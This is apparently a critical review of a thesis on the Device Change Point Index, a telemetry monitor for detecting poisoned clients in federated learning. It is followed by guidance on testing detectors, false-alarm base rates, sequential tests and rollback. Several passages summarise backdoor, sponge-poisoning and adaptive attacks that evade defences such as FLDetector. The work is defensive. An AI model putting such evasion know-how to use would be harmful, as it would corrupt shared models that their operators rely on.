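### How the Device Change Point Index works

Kuchida's pilot with the thermal camera trained a model to recognise traffic signs on a single Raspberry Pi 4. It compared clean data with data in which 5 to 20 per cent of the pictures had a wrong label or a black patch. With patches on 20 per cent of the pictures, the average temperature rose by 5.3°C. Training took 18 to 22 per cent longer, depending on the kind of poisoning. Some of the extra heat may come from the longer run.

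The Device Change Point Index replaces the camera with an agent. It compares each device with its own past behaviour, so clients can have different hardware. It counts how often the device's measurements shift from one level to another and raises an alarm if they shift too often.

#### Finding the changes

In the experiments, an open-source agent called Telegraf recorded processor use, memory use, disk activity and processor temperature at regular intervals. An algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) then divided the recording into segments. It chooses the $m$ change points that minimise

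$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1}\ \sum_{t \in \text{segment } j} (x_t - \bar x_j)^2 + \beta m$$

where $x_t$ is the reading at time $t$, $\bar x_j$ is the average of segment $j$, and $\beta$ is a penalty for each change point. Without the penalty, the algorithm would treat every small fluctuation as a change.

Suppose the processor load is 20, 22, 21, 70, 72 and 71 per cent. As a single segment, these readings average 46, and their squared distances from that average add up to 3,754. Splitting them after the third reading gives two segments with averages of 21 and 71, and reduces the sum of squared distances to 4. With a penalty of 100 for the split, the total is 104, which is less than 3,754, so PELT keeps the split. A second split would reduce the sum by at most 1.5 and add another 100, so PELT records only one change.

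The result depends heavily on the penalty and on how often the agent takes a reading. The thesis doesn't give either figure or explain how the four measurements become one series, so readers can't reproduce the index exactly from the text. The cost function uses squared distances from a segment's average, so it detects only shifts in the average, although the thesis states that it also detects shifts in the variance.

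#### The three formulas

The Change Point Index (CPI) is the number of changes divided by the duration $T$ of the recording:

$$\text{CPI} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{CP}(t)$$

Here $\text{CP}(t)$ is 1 if there is a change at time $t$ and 0 otherwise.

The operator calibrates each device by measuring this rate twice, once while the device is idle for an hour and once while it trains on clean data for ten rounds. The difference is the threshold:

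$$\theta = \left|\text{CPI}_{\text{idle}} - \text{CPI}_{\text{clean}}\right|$$

During real training, the monitor calculates the Device Change Point Index (DCPI) of client $k$:

$$\text{DCPI}_k = \left|\text{CPI}_k - \theta\right|$$

It raises an alarm if $\text{DCPI}_k$ is greater than $\theta$.

Suppose a device shows 10 changes per 1,000 s when idle and 30 when training on clean data, and the threshold is 20. Another clean run with 30 changes scores 10, which is below the threshold, so it raises no alarm. A run with 45 changes scores 25 and raises an alarm.

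The formulas are simpler than they look. Because a change rate can't be negative, $|\text{CPI}_k - \theta|$ is greater than $\theta$ only if $\text{CPI}_k$ is greater than $2\theta$. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when the device shows more than twice as many changes as the difference between its clean and idle rates. This makes the alarm depend on the idle rate in a strange way, even if clean training always looks the same:

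| Changes when idle | Changes in clean training | Threshold | Score of a clean run | Alarm on a clean run | Changes needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 28 | 2 | No | More than 56 |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | No | More than 40 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 | Yes | More than 20 |

When training causes more changes than idling, a clean run scores exactly the idle rate, so it sets off a false alarm if training causes fewer than twice as many changes as idling. If training causes fewer changes than idling, the false alarms continue until it falls to two-thirds of the idle rate. On a very quiet device, the monitor can miss poisoning because it doesn't react until poisoning nearly doubles the number of changes.

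Kuchida subtracts the idle rate to cancel the effect of other software on the device. This removes the effect from the threshold, but not from the run that the monitor compares with it. If other software adds 15 changes to every measurement in the first example, the idle rate becomes 25, the clean rate becomes 45 and the threshold stays at 20. A clean run now scores 25 and raises an alarm.

A more natural score would be the distance from the device's own clean rate, with a tolerance based on how much repeated clean runs differ. It would also detect runs with unusually few changes, which the printed rule never does.

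### Tests on ten Raspberry Pis

The main experiments used ten Raspberry Pi 4 computers as clients, in a room kept at about 23°C. The clients trained a network with about 2 million parameters to sort pictures of waste into six classes, such as glass and cardboard. All ten had data from the same distribution, which makes the test easier than real use.

Kuchida tried four kinds of poisoning: blurring pictures, covering part of them with a bright patch, flipping labels, and hiding a short text message in the pictures. The last method changes only the lowest bit of a colour value, so 200 might become 201. Poisoning affected 5 to 30 per cent of a client's data, on one, four, seven or all ten devices.

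In federated learning, the index rose with the share of poisoned data. The correlation was 0.92 for hidden messages, 0.84 for blurring and for patches, and 0.76 for flipped labels. In split learning, the index also differed significantly between poisoned and clean devices.

To test the index under background load, Kuchida ran up to 12 extra processes, each using about a tenth of a processor core, until training and background work together used nearly all of the processor's capacity. The change rates of idle and clean devices stayed stable, and the index still separated poisoned from clean devices, though less consistently for flipped labels. These synthetic processes are probably a gentler test than a phone whose owner opens and closes apps. In the thesis, Kuchida lists false alarms on multi-purpose devices as a limitation and expects the best results on devices with one stable task.

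The reported detection accuracy comes from two standard classifiers, not from the alarm rule. Kuchida trained them to label each device in each round as clean or poisoned. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The other is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a sample according to the most similar examples it has stored. Both were trained on 80 per cent of the samples and tested on the rest.

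| Information given to the classifier | Random forest, federated | Random forest, split | Nearest neighbour, federated | Nearest neighbour, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPI only | 77% | 81% | 75% | 78% |
| DCPI and CPI | 77% | 81% | 75% | 77% |
| DCPI, CPI and global accuracy | 83% | 76% | 76% | 71% |
| DCPI, CPI, global accuracy and loss | 87% | 78% | 73% | 65% |

Another test applied split learning to traffic signs with a pre-trained network, MobileNetV3-Small. With the index alone, the random forest reached 81 per cent accuracy and the nearest-neighbour classifier 78 per cent. The results chapter gives no false-alarm rate for the printed rule, so an operator who uses that rule can't expect these accuracies.

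### What the classifiers may have learned instead

An accuracy of 77 or 81 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a monitor that labelled every device as poisoned would be right 55 per cent of the time. This assumes that every poisoned configuration contributed equally, so that an average of 5.5 of the ten devices were poisoned.

This figure can rise further without any information about a device's behaviour. A classifier given only the number of poisoned devices out of ten can guess the more common label for every device. It will be right 90 per cent of the time with one poisoned device, 60 per cent with four, 70 per cent with seven and 100 per cent with ten, for an average of 80 per cent. Global accuracy is a good guide to how many devices are poisoned, since it fell steadily as that number rose. This may explain why adding global accuracy and loss improved the random forest's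 result from 77 to 87 per cent in federated learning. But global accuracy is the same for all ten devices in a round, so an operator can't use it to decide which of them to investigate.

Knowing which device a sample came from could also help the classifier. The thesis gives an example in which devices 1 to 7 are poisoned and 8 to 10 are clean. If the experiments always poisoned the lowest-numbered devices, device 1 was poisoned in every configuration and device 10 in only a quarter of them. A guess based on the device's number alone would then be right 70 per cent of the time, and a classifier that could infer both the device and the number of poisoned devices would always be right. The index could help the classifier identify the device, because each device has its own threshold.

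The sample split makes such shortcuts easier to learn. In the thesis, each round from each device was a separate sample, and nothing suggests that whole sessions were held back for testing. Rounds from the same session, with the same devices and nearly the same global loss, could therefore appear in both the training and test data.

One result from the traffic sign test fits this suspicion. A support vector machine, which draws a smooth boundary between two classes, reached only 52 per cent with the index alone. The random forest and the nearest-neighbour classifier, which can memorise narrow ranges of values, reached about 80 per cent. If a high index meant poisoning, all three should have done reasonably well. The support vector machine may instead have had poor settings. Testing the classifiers on complete sessions and devices left out of training would show which explanation is right.

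The least encouraging result comes from the most direct comparison of individual devices, a trial in which seven of the ten devices trained on data with 30 per cent of the pictures blurred. Over 20 rounds, their average index was no higher than that of the three clean devices. Kuchida points to their greater variability, but their variance was only 15 per cent higher. If the values follow a normal distribution, a monitor would need more than 400 rounds from one device to distinguish this difference from chance with reasonable confidence. In the reference deployment, that would take over nine hours, even if the device took part in every round.

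The thesis reports a statistically significant difference between the two groups in this trial. However, its test statistic of 12,532 exceeds 8,400, the maximum possible with 20 rounds from each of the ten devices. Either the test used more data than the text describes, or the figure is wrong.

### Why altered pictures would change a processor's load

A neural network performs the same number of multiplications on a blurred picture as on a sharp one of the same size. The number of operations depends on the size of the model, the size of the picture and the number of training steps. Flipping a label changes even less, because the picture stays the same and only the error at the end is different.

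Kuchida found that the gradients of poisoned and clean training differed more as poisoning increased. But calculating a large gradient takes as many operations as calculating a small one, so the difference in gradients does not imply a difference in the device's workload.

Poisoning could still change the total amount of work by changing when training stops. The pilot, where training took longer, fits this explanation, but in the main federated experiment poisoning shortened training. Clean training usually converged within 40 rounds, whereas with all ten devices poisoned at 30 per cent, it stopped around round 7 because the model was no longer improving. Each client trained for a fixed five passes over its data per round, and all clients stopped together, so a change in the number of rounds can't explain why a poisoned device would behave differently from a clean one within the same round.

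#### The values themselves can affect heat

In one well-documented effect, data change how much power a processor uses without changing the number of operations. Transistors use energy when they switch, and they switch more often if successive numbers differ. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, multiplied large matrices filled either with one repeated value or with random values. Random values increased power from 239 to 398 watts on a graphics processor and from 158 to 188 watts (19 per cent) on an ordinary processor, where the running time barely changed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews this research and describes another study in which power varied by almost 40 per cent, again with no consistent effect on running time.

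This effect could make temperature a useful signal, but it would not show up as a higher processor load. It also does not explain why the device with patched pictures got hotter in the pilot, since a patch of a single colour makes a picture more uniform, which should reduce power slightly. And constant and random matrices differ far more than a clean photograph and one with a few altered bits.

The most relevant measurements of power during training on poisoned data show no usable pattern. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and raised the share of poisoned data from 5 to 40 per cent in steps of 5. Energy use rose somewhat when more than 15 per cent of the data was poisoned but showed no clear trend, and they concluded that it does not depend on the poisoning rate. This is only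 indirect evidence about clients, because they measured a defence that splits the data into 15 parts and trains a separate model on each. Increasing the number of parts from 15 to 500 had a much clearer effect, adding more than 200 watt-hours, or just over 10 per cent.

#### Something else may have differed

Global accuracy in Kuchida's federated experiments gives another reason for caution. It was 73.6 per cent without poisoning.

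| Poisoned devices | Hidden message in 5% of pictures | Hidden message in 30% | Labels flipped in 5% | Labels flipped in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 70.8% | 70.2% | 70.1% |
| 4 | 64.4% | 65.6% | 62.9% | 59.3% |
| 7 | 55.9% | 53.9% | 53.2% | 43.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 51.2% | 50.3% | 36.6% |

When every device hid a message in one in every 20 pictures, accuracy fell by 22 percentage points. Hiding messages in six times as many pictures made almost no further difference. Changing the lowest bits of so few pictures seems unlikely to do this much damage. More plausibly, the poisoned clients differed from the clean ones in some other way, such as how the software prepared or loaded their pictures. If so, the telemetry may have picked up that difference instead of the poisoning.

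The hidden messages also produced the strongest correlation with the index, although they alter the pictures least. File formats could be the reason. JPEG compression destroys a message in the lowest bits, so if the altered pictures were saved to disk, they needed a lossless format. Lossless files are usually larger and are decoded differently. All poisoning took place before training, but the thesis doesn't specify how the pictures were stored.

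A control experiment could test this by having one group of devices train on clean pictures that had gone through the same loading and saving steps as the poisoned ones. If the index rose for these devices too, the monitor would be detecting how the data was prepared.

#### Attacks that do increase the workload

Telemetry has a clearer purpose against attacks that aim to waste energy. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes sponge poisoning, in which the attacker changes the training objective so that the trained model produces fewer zeros in its internal calculations. Hardware that saves energy on zeros then uses more power whenever it runs the model. Wang and Huang showed in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) that the attack also works on mobile processors.

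The extra energy use appears when people use the model, so a monitor that runs only during training could miss it. The survey also describes an attack that alters part of the training data to make useful features harder to learn, so that training takes more resources. Kuchida expects ordinary poisoning to have the same effect, but in this attack it is the attacker's goal.

### The cost of an agent on every device

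Telemetry adds only about 38 kB per round to the reference deployment's traffic, and the agent runs while the client trains, so it should add almost no time to the round. At one reading a second, 60 s of training produces only 60 values per measurement, and PELT can find the changes in them almost instantly.

Kuchida calls the method lightweight, but the thesis does not report the agent's processor, memory or energy use. Any such measurement should cover the agent as well as the index, because an agent that wakes up often can disturb the readings it takes. Short rounds also make the index coarse. If a device normally shows three changes during 60 s of training, one more change raises its rate by a third.

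Calibration takes longer than the calculation. An hour of idling and ten clean rounds of 79 s take about 73 minutes per device. In a fleet of 1,000 phones with 20 clients per round, a typical phone takes part ten times in about 500 rounds, or 11 hours of training. The operator must also know that the data are clean during that time. If the camera lens is already dirty, the device will learn the poisoned state as normal. A new model or a major software update probably requires recalibration, since either can change how the device behaves.

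Sharing one profile among many devices would save time but would also let attackers interfere. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues trained their autoencoder by federated learning with 12 clients. With plain averaging, a single client that supplied recordings of an attack as normal data reduced the detector's F1 score below 70 per cent. Using the coordinate-wise median instead made the detector more robust, especially when the attackers were Raspberry Pi 3 devices.

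Detection takes several rounds. If a monitor is right 77 per cent of the time in each round, a majority vote over five rounds would be right 92 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a device with unusual but harmless behaviour tends to behave that way in every round.

Malware that controls the device can also alter the agent's readings. An external sensor avoids this problem but costs more. Thermal cameras at $500 each would cost $10,000 for 20 devices, and each camera needs a clear view of the circuit board. A power meter responds faster because, as Garg and colleagues found, a chip draws power immediately but takes about a second to warm up.

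As of December 2026, the Device Change Point Index appears to have no journal or conference paper and no independent replication. A 2025 IEEE workshop accepted part of the thesis, which also covers a separate system for setting up distributed learning with language models. An operator who tries the index should treat it as an experiment and run it alongside an established monitor.

### What telemetry reveals about the owner

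Kuchida warns that others could use measurements of processor load and memory use to infer a person's activity patterns, the task a device is performing or weaknesses in its system, even though these measurements contain no photographs or messages. The timestamps alone may show when a phone's owner usually goes to bed, since many phones train only while they charge.

Research on side-channel attacks supports this concern. *FLARE* (2025) shows that an observer can infer the architecture of a federated client's model from the client's network traffic without reading its contents. It also cites earlier work in which training times revealed the size of a client's data set and power measurements reflected a device's workload. A hospital's telemetry could therefore reveal roughly how many patients' records it holds.

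The monitor can also leak information. Losada and colleagues point out that a defence may have a recognisable pattern of energy use. An attacker who sees the pattern can work out which defence is running and switch to an attack it doesn't cover.

The safest arrangement for the owner's privacy is to analyse the readings on the device and delete them after each round. The device then sends only its index or a yes-or-no verdict, which reveals much less than a second-by-second recording. In the published algorithm, however, the server does the calculation, and the better-performing federated classifier also needs the model's global accuracy and loss. Moving the calculation to the device also leaves the server with no readings to check, so a compromised device can report a normal result.

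## Testing a monitor, setting its alarm and acting on it

Kuchida's telemetry experiments probably included more poisoned devices than clean ones. In real use, few clients will be malicious, and the monitor will have to handle new devices and sessions. An operator should therefore test a monitor under the conditions of the planned deployment before relying on a published detection rate. The test results also help the operator decide how strong the evidence must be to trigger an alarm and what the system should do when one goes off.

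### A test that resembles the deployment

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) examined the experiments in 50 papers on defences against poisoning. About 30 per cent used only MNIST, half gave all clients the same kind of data, and 40 per cent tried only simple attacks such as random noise. Just 24 per cent tested a large fleet of devices, and 4 per cent reported results for individual clients.

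The following procedure avoids these weaknesses and works for any monitor:

1. Give the test clients data that differ in amount and in the mix of classes, ideally real data from the deployment.
2. Divide whole clients and whole training sessions between tuning and testing, so that none appears in both.
3. Set the alarm threshold on clean tuning runs and leave it unchanged.
4. Make between 1 and 10 per cent of the clients malicious, and select the clients for each round at random.
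5. Include attacks that played no part in tuning, and at least one by someone who knows how the monitor works.
6. Record false alarms for each client, missed attacks, the detection delay and the model's accuracy on each class.
7. Measure the added time, memory and traffic on the slowest device the system will support.

How a test divides its data among clients can determine the result. Khan and colleagues compared two common methods. One gives all clients about the same number of examples and usually some of every class. The other draws each client's mix from a Dirichlet distribution, so clients hold very different amounts of data and different classes, as in real data. They trained a model on pictures of clothing and defended it with the trimmed mean. As they made the clients' data less alike, accuracy under attack fell from 84 to 75 per cent with the first method and from 80 to 59 per cent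 with the second.

An operator can set the threshold as *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) does, by taking the scores from runs without attackers and picking the value that only a chosen fraction of them exceeds. If that fraction is 1 per cent and there are 2,000 such scores, 20 lie above the threshold.

The range of 1 to 10 per cent comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and included slow devices and lost connections. They averaged each attack's success over the last tenth of the rounds because many backdoors appeared and disappeared during training. One attack briefly did very well on a set of shopping records, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same setting, so a routine test would have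 exposed it.

Testing a monitor is slow when attackers are rare. With 1 per cent of clients malicious, the reference deployment selects an attacker once every five rounds on average, so collecting 100 poisoned updates takes 500 rounds, or 11 hours. It is quicker to measure false alarms in clean runs and missed attacks in runs with more attackers, then calculate the result for a lower share of attackers. This is reliable only for monitors that evaluate each client separately, because Krum and other methods that compare clients make different errors when more of the clients are malicious.

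The clean runs still need to be long. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 300 independent trials could still have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. *FedVal* (2023) also points out that an unlikely round is likely to occur at some point in long training. If a tenth of a large pool is malicious, a defence that tolerates six attackers among the 20 clients sampled each round will face more than six in about seven of 3,000 rounds.

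### How defences did when others tested them

Khan and colleagues retested three defences. When 20 per cent of clients were malicious, the trimmed mean lost less than 1 per cent of its accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 per cent on CIFAR-10. FLDetector, which predicts each client's update from its earlier ones, caught every attacker on MNIST and on the clothing pictures, with no false alarms. It caught none on FEMNIST, where each client holds one person's handwriting.

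They then had the attackers adapt to FLDetector. Across 32 combinations of data set, training algorithm and share of attackers, FLDetector missed every attacker in 20 and caught them all in only two. At worst, it also flagged 62 per cent of the honest clients. These attackers could see honest clients' updates, which Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic, so the figures are close to a worst case. Even so, they show that a perfect score on MNIST is weak evidence that a monitor will catch attackers who adapt to it.

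Overall accuracy can hide much of the damage. When Khan and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the CIFAR-10 examples from every class but one, the attacked model's overall accuracy was 48 per cent, but its average accuracy across the ten classes was 27 per cent.

### Why accuracy misleads when poisoning is rare

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 client-rounds, each of which is one client's contribution to one round, and 10 of them are poisoned. It flags 80 per cent of the poisoned ones and 20 per cent of the clean ones. That makes 8 true alarms and 198 false ones, so only 3.9 per cent of its alarms are correct. Its accuracy is 80 per cent, which is lower than the 99 per cent that a monitor would score by never raising an alarm.

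In general, if $p$ is the share of client-rounds that are poisoned, $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of clean ones that it flags, then

$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

The table gives the share of alarms that are true when the monitor catches 80 per cent of poisoned client-rounds.

| Poisoned client-rounds | 20% of clean ones flagged | 5% flagged | 1% flagged |
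|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 90% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 7% |

Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network where two break-ins a day leave 20 traces among a million log entries. Even if a detector catches every trace and wrongly flags only one entry in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2 per cent of its alarms are true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would keep paying attention to them.

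Precision, the share of alarms that are true, depends on the share of clients that are malicious, so a result from a test with many attackers doesn't apply when there are few. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports a precision of 85 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent of clients malicious. These figures imply that the method flagged about 11 per cent of honest clients. If recall and this false-alarm rate stayed the same with 1 per cent of clients malicious, precision would drop to about 8 per cent.

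The same paper argues that false positives matter less when most clients are honest, and *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (2021) also puts recall ahead of precision. Favoring recall is reasonable if the server loses one update among many similar ones, but it is a poor rule if the flagged clients are the only ones with text in a certain dialect.

### Alarms about clients and alarms about rounds

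A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means different things for different monitors. If it applies to each client, a clean round with 20 clients produces one false alarm on average, and 64 per cent of clean rounds have at least one. Leaving out only the flagged updates loses a twentieth of the honest work, but discarding every round with a flagged client would throw away nearly two-thirds of all clean rounds. To discard only one clean round in twenty, the false-alarm rate per client would have to be about 0.26 per cent.

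A test of the global model gives one result per round. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it discards 150 of 3,000 clean rounds, or 3.3 hours in the reference deployment.

Poisoned rounds are also much more common than poisoned clients. When 1 per cent of clients are malicious, 18 per cent of rounds with 20 clients include at least one attacker. When 5 of 100 are malicious, Gabrielli and colleagues put the figure at 68 per cent. If 1 per cent of clients are malicious and a monitor has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about 78 per cent of alarms about rounds are true, compared with 14 per cent of alarms about clients. But acting on a true alarm about a round usually means discarding 19 honest updates to remove one poisoned one.

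Raising the threshold reduces false alarms at the price of more missed attacks. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (2023) first compares successive rounds for signs of an attack and then looks for outliers among the clients. If the threshold is $\lambda$ standard deviations above the mean score, the paper limits the chance of flagging an honest client to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}$$

This false-alarm rate is 2.7 per cent for $\lambda = 2$ and 0.15 per cent for $\lambda = 3$. But the formula assumes that honest scores follow a normal distribution, and a few clients with unusual data can easily break that assumption. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026) estimates the spread of honest scores from the data instead. It also sets its threshold to limit the share of flagged machines that are honest, which is closer to what an operator wants to know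 than the false-alarm rate.

### Collecting evidence over several rounds

One alarm is weak evidence, but several alarms about the same client can be strong evidence. A monitor with 80 per cent detection and 20 per cent false alarms is four times as likely to flag a poisoned client as a clean one. Each alarm therefore multiplies the odds that the client is malicious by four, and each round without an alarm divides them by four. If 1 per cent of clients are malicious, the odds start at 1 to 99. The probability rises to 4 per cent after one alarm, 14 per cent after two, 39 per cent after three, 72 per cent after four and 91 per cent after five.

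This leads to a simple sequential test. The server keeps a score for each client, adding 1 in each round the monitor flags it and subtracting 1 in each round it does not. The score never falls below zero, so an attacker cannot build up a negative score by behaving well at first. The server acts when the score reaches a limit. With a limit of 5, a client that the monitor flags in every round except the third has scores of 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the server acts after the seventh round.

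| Limit | Average appearances before the server acts on an attacker | Average appearances before it acts on an honest client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 135 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 2,265 |
| 7 | 11.1 | 36,395 |

Raising the limit from 1 to 5 makes detection six times slower and wrongful action 453 times rarer. In a consortium where every client joins every round, a limit of 5 means a detection delay of about ten minutes. Among 1,000 phones, where each takes part once in 50 rounds, the delay is about 390 rounds, or eight and a half hours. False alarms have more chances to occur in the consortium, where 20 members make 60,000 appearances in 3,000 rounds. If all were honest and the server readmitted each one after a false alarm, it would act wrongly about 26 times with a limit of 5 and once or twice with a limit of 7.

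Weaker attacks take longer to detect. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) simulated a sequential test with ten clients, five of which turned malicious at step 250 of 500. The test raised a false alarm in 4.6 per cent of runs without an attack. It detected the strongest attack at step 335 on average, and one a third as strong at step 412. It detected the weakest attack, a sixth as strong as the strongest, in only 17 per cent of runs.

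#### Errors that repeat

The figures in the table assume that false alarms strike honest clients at random. In practice, they often hit the same clients repeatedly. In tests by Subramanian and colleagues, for example, FedMAST rejected updates from five honest clients 69 per cent of the time. At that rate, a client reaches a limit of 5 after 11 appearances on average, hardly later than a real attacker. More evidence strengthens the case that such a client is unusual, but not that it is malicious.

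*AntiFLipper* (2025) tries to correct for one cause of this. Each client reports how well the current model does on its data and how its labels are distributed, and the server works out what accuracy to expect from that mix. Suppose the model gets 50 per cent of a hard class right and 90 per cent of an easy one. A client with 80 per cent of its data in the hard class should then report 58 per cent. If it reports 57 per cent, its accuracy is only 1 point below expectation, although it may be far below the average client's. The correction relies on clients reporting honestly and doesn't help a client whose examples are unusual within their class.

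Other systems add up the evidence differently. *FedTrident* (2026), designed for cars that classify road conditions, raises a client's rating after a good update, lowers it after a bad one and blacklists the client when the rating gets too low. The operator can make the penalty larger than the reward. *TrustFed* (2023) calculates a probability for every possible combination of malicious clients and acts only when one of these probabilities passes a threshold. Five clients have 32 possible combinations but 20 have more than a million, so this method would not scale to a fleet of phones.

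### How common poisoning is in production

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends heavily on how many clients are malicious, and researchers disagree about that number. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that the literature had exaggerated it. Many papers assumed that attackers control a quarter of the clients, which for Google's keyboard would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each or take over other people's, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do this could make more money from bank fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed an upper limit of 0.1 per cent of clients for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for manipulated updates.

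They called even plain averaging highly robust at these levels, but in their own tests on FEMNIST, manipulated updates from 0.01 per cent of clients cut its accuracy from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent. Simple defences such as norm clipping did better, usually keeping the loss of accuracy below 1 percentage point even when 1 per cent of clients were malicious. Khan and colleagues later found that plain averaging was unaffected when fewer than 2 per cent of clients were malicious, in a language task with more than 300,000 clients.

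Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks, so their results provide little evidence about backdoors. They also assumed that the operator can keep out fake accounts, and much of the later dispute is about this assumption. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, note that one laptop can imitate many phones. Their attack defeated eight defences without using any information about the defence or honest clients, and they concluded that federated learning is "considerably less robust than previously thought".

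*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) assumes that an attacker pays $1 for a fake client and $100 for a compromised one. In a system with norm clipping and 3,400 clients, compromising 170 of them cost $17,000 and lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points. Adding 1,458 fake clients, so that they made up 30 per cent of the total, cost $1,458 and lowered accuracy by 17 points. The result depends on the assumed price of a fake client, which would be much higher if every client had to prove that it runs on a genuine phone.

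The two most recent papers suggest different levels of risk. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) answers the objection that attackers can't coordinate thousands of devices. Its malicious clients never communicate with each other, and the attack still got past eight defences. Chen and colleagues conclude that most published tests substantially overstate the risk but that backdoors remain a real threat. Under their realistic conditions, several attacks failed on tabular hospital and shopping records, while some still worked well on images and text. They tested only plain averaging and left out their unfinished results for untargeted attacks.

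One of their arguments underestimates how often an attacker can take part in consecutive rounds. They calculate that if a tenth of clients train in each round, a given client has a 0.001 per cent chance of being in five consecutive rounds. But an attacker who controls several clients doesn't need the same one each time. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, at least one takes part in 67 per cent of rounds, and the chance of five such rounds in a row is 13 per cent.

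Operators have mostly sided with the sceptics, or at least have not acted on the warnings. Of 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, 11 offer no specific protection against poisoning. A very low share of attackers seems plausible for a large keyboard app that checks its devices. If 0.01 per cent of devices were attackers, the reference deployment would select one attacker in 500 rounds, and a monitor with 80 per cent detection and 20 per cent false alarms would raise about 2,500 false alarms for each true one. An app that accepts any new account can't assume such a low share, and neither can a consortium, where one compromised member in 20 is already 5 per cent. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such a compromise unlikely because members have contracts and professionally maintained software, but these safeguards don't make a break-in less serious if it happens.

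### What to do after an alarm

The right response depends on how much a false alarm would cost. The table shows this for the reference deployment.

| Response | Training lost to a false alarm | Effect on an honest client with unusual data |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the client's weight | About half an update | The model learns less from it |
| Leave out its update this round | One update | The model learns nothing from it this round |
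| Exclude it permanently | All its future updates | The model may stop working well for people like its user |
| Discard the round | 20 updates, 79 s and 1,600 MB | Its work is lost, along with everyone else's |
| Go back 100 rounds | 2,000 updates, 2.2 hours and 160 GB | The same, for 100 rounds |

Lowering a client's weight is the mildest response, but it does little against an update that an attacker has scaled up, so the server should clip updates as well. It can also be unfair to clients with rare data. *FedPCA* (2025) found that these clients, like clients with wrong labels, have higher losses than ordinary clients. Reducing the weight of high-loss clients therefore gives rare data less influence, while increasing it for fairness gives wrong labels more. The unfairness is less visible than exclusion because a client whose weight is always low never appears in a list of exclusions, so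 the operator should track average weights too.

A single alarm should not permanently exclude a client. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an honest client that takes part ten times has a 40 per cent chance of being flagged at least once. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites research showing that such mistakes particularly affect minority groups. A safer policy is to leave out the update after one alarm, exclude the client only after a sequential test, and have a person review the case. The reviewer could check whether the client's data are merely unusual, for example by asking the client's owner to run a test locally. Readmitting the client on trial would also limit the harm from a mistake.

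Discarding a round is sometimes the only option, since a test of the global model doesn't identify the attacker. But discarding rounds lets an attacker stop training altogether. If 5 of 100 clients were malicious and attacked blatantly whenever they were selected, the server would discard about two-thirds of its rounds. FedMAST limits this by first trying to build a safe update from the clients that pass its checks. It keeps the old model only if the number of clients that pass is below a set minimum.

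#### Going back to an earlier model

If poisoning went on for many rounds before the alarm, excluding the attacker doesn't remove the damage already in the model. The operator needs a saved copy from before the attack. Saving the 40 MB model every tenth round takes only 12 GB over 3,000 rounds, but repeating the training lost during the sequential test's 390-round delay on phones would take eight and a half hours and 624 GB of traffic.

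Choosing which saved model to restore is difficult because the first alarm doesn't show when the attack began. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) estimates how much the identified attackers had influenced each saved model and picks the latest one below a set limit. This preserves more of the honest clients' training than starting again, but the server needs information about individual clients' past updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

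*FedRecover* (2022) reduces the clients' work by estimating most of their new updates from stored ones and asking for real updates only occasionally. In the reference deployment, storing every update would take 800 MB per round, or 2.4 TB for 3,000 rounds. The paper reports large savings for clients even when the detector makes mistakes, but Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell. When the detector missed 30 per cent of attackers and wrongly removed 30 per cent of honest clients, the recovered model reached 67 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent before the attack. In another of their tests, FedRecover reached about 76 per cent with a fifth of the usual client updates, while retraining from scratch with the same number of real updates reached about 80 per cent.
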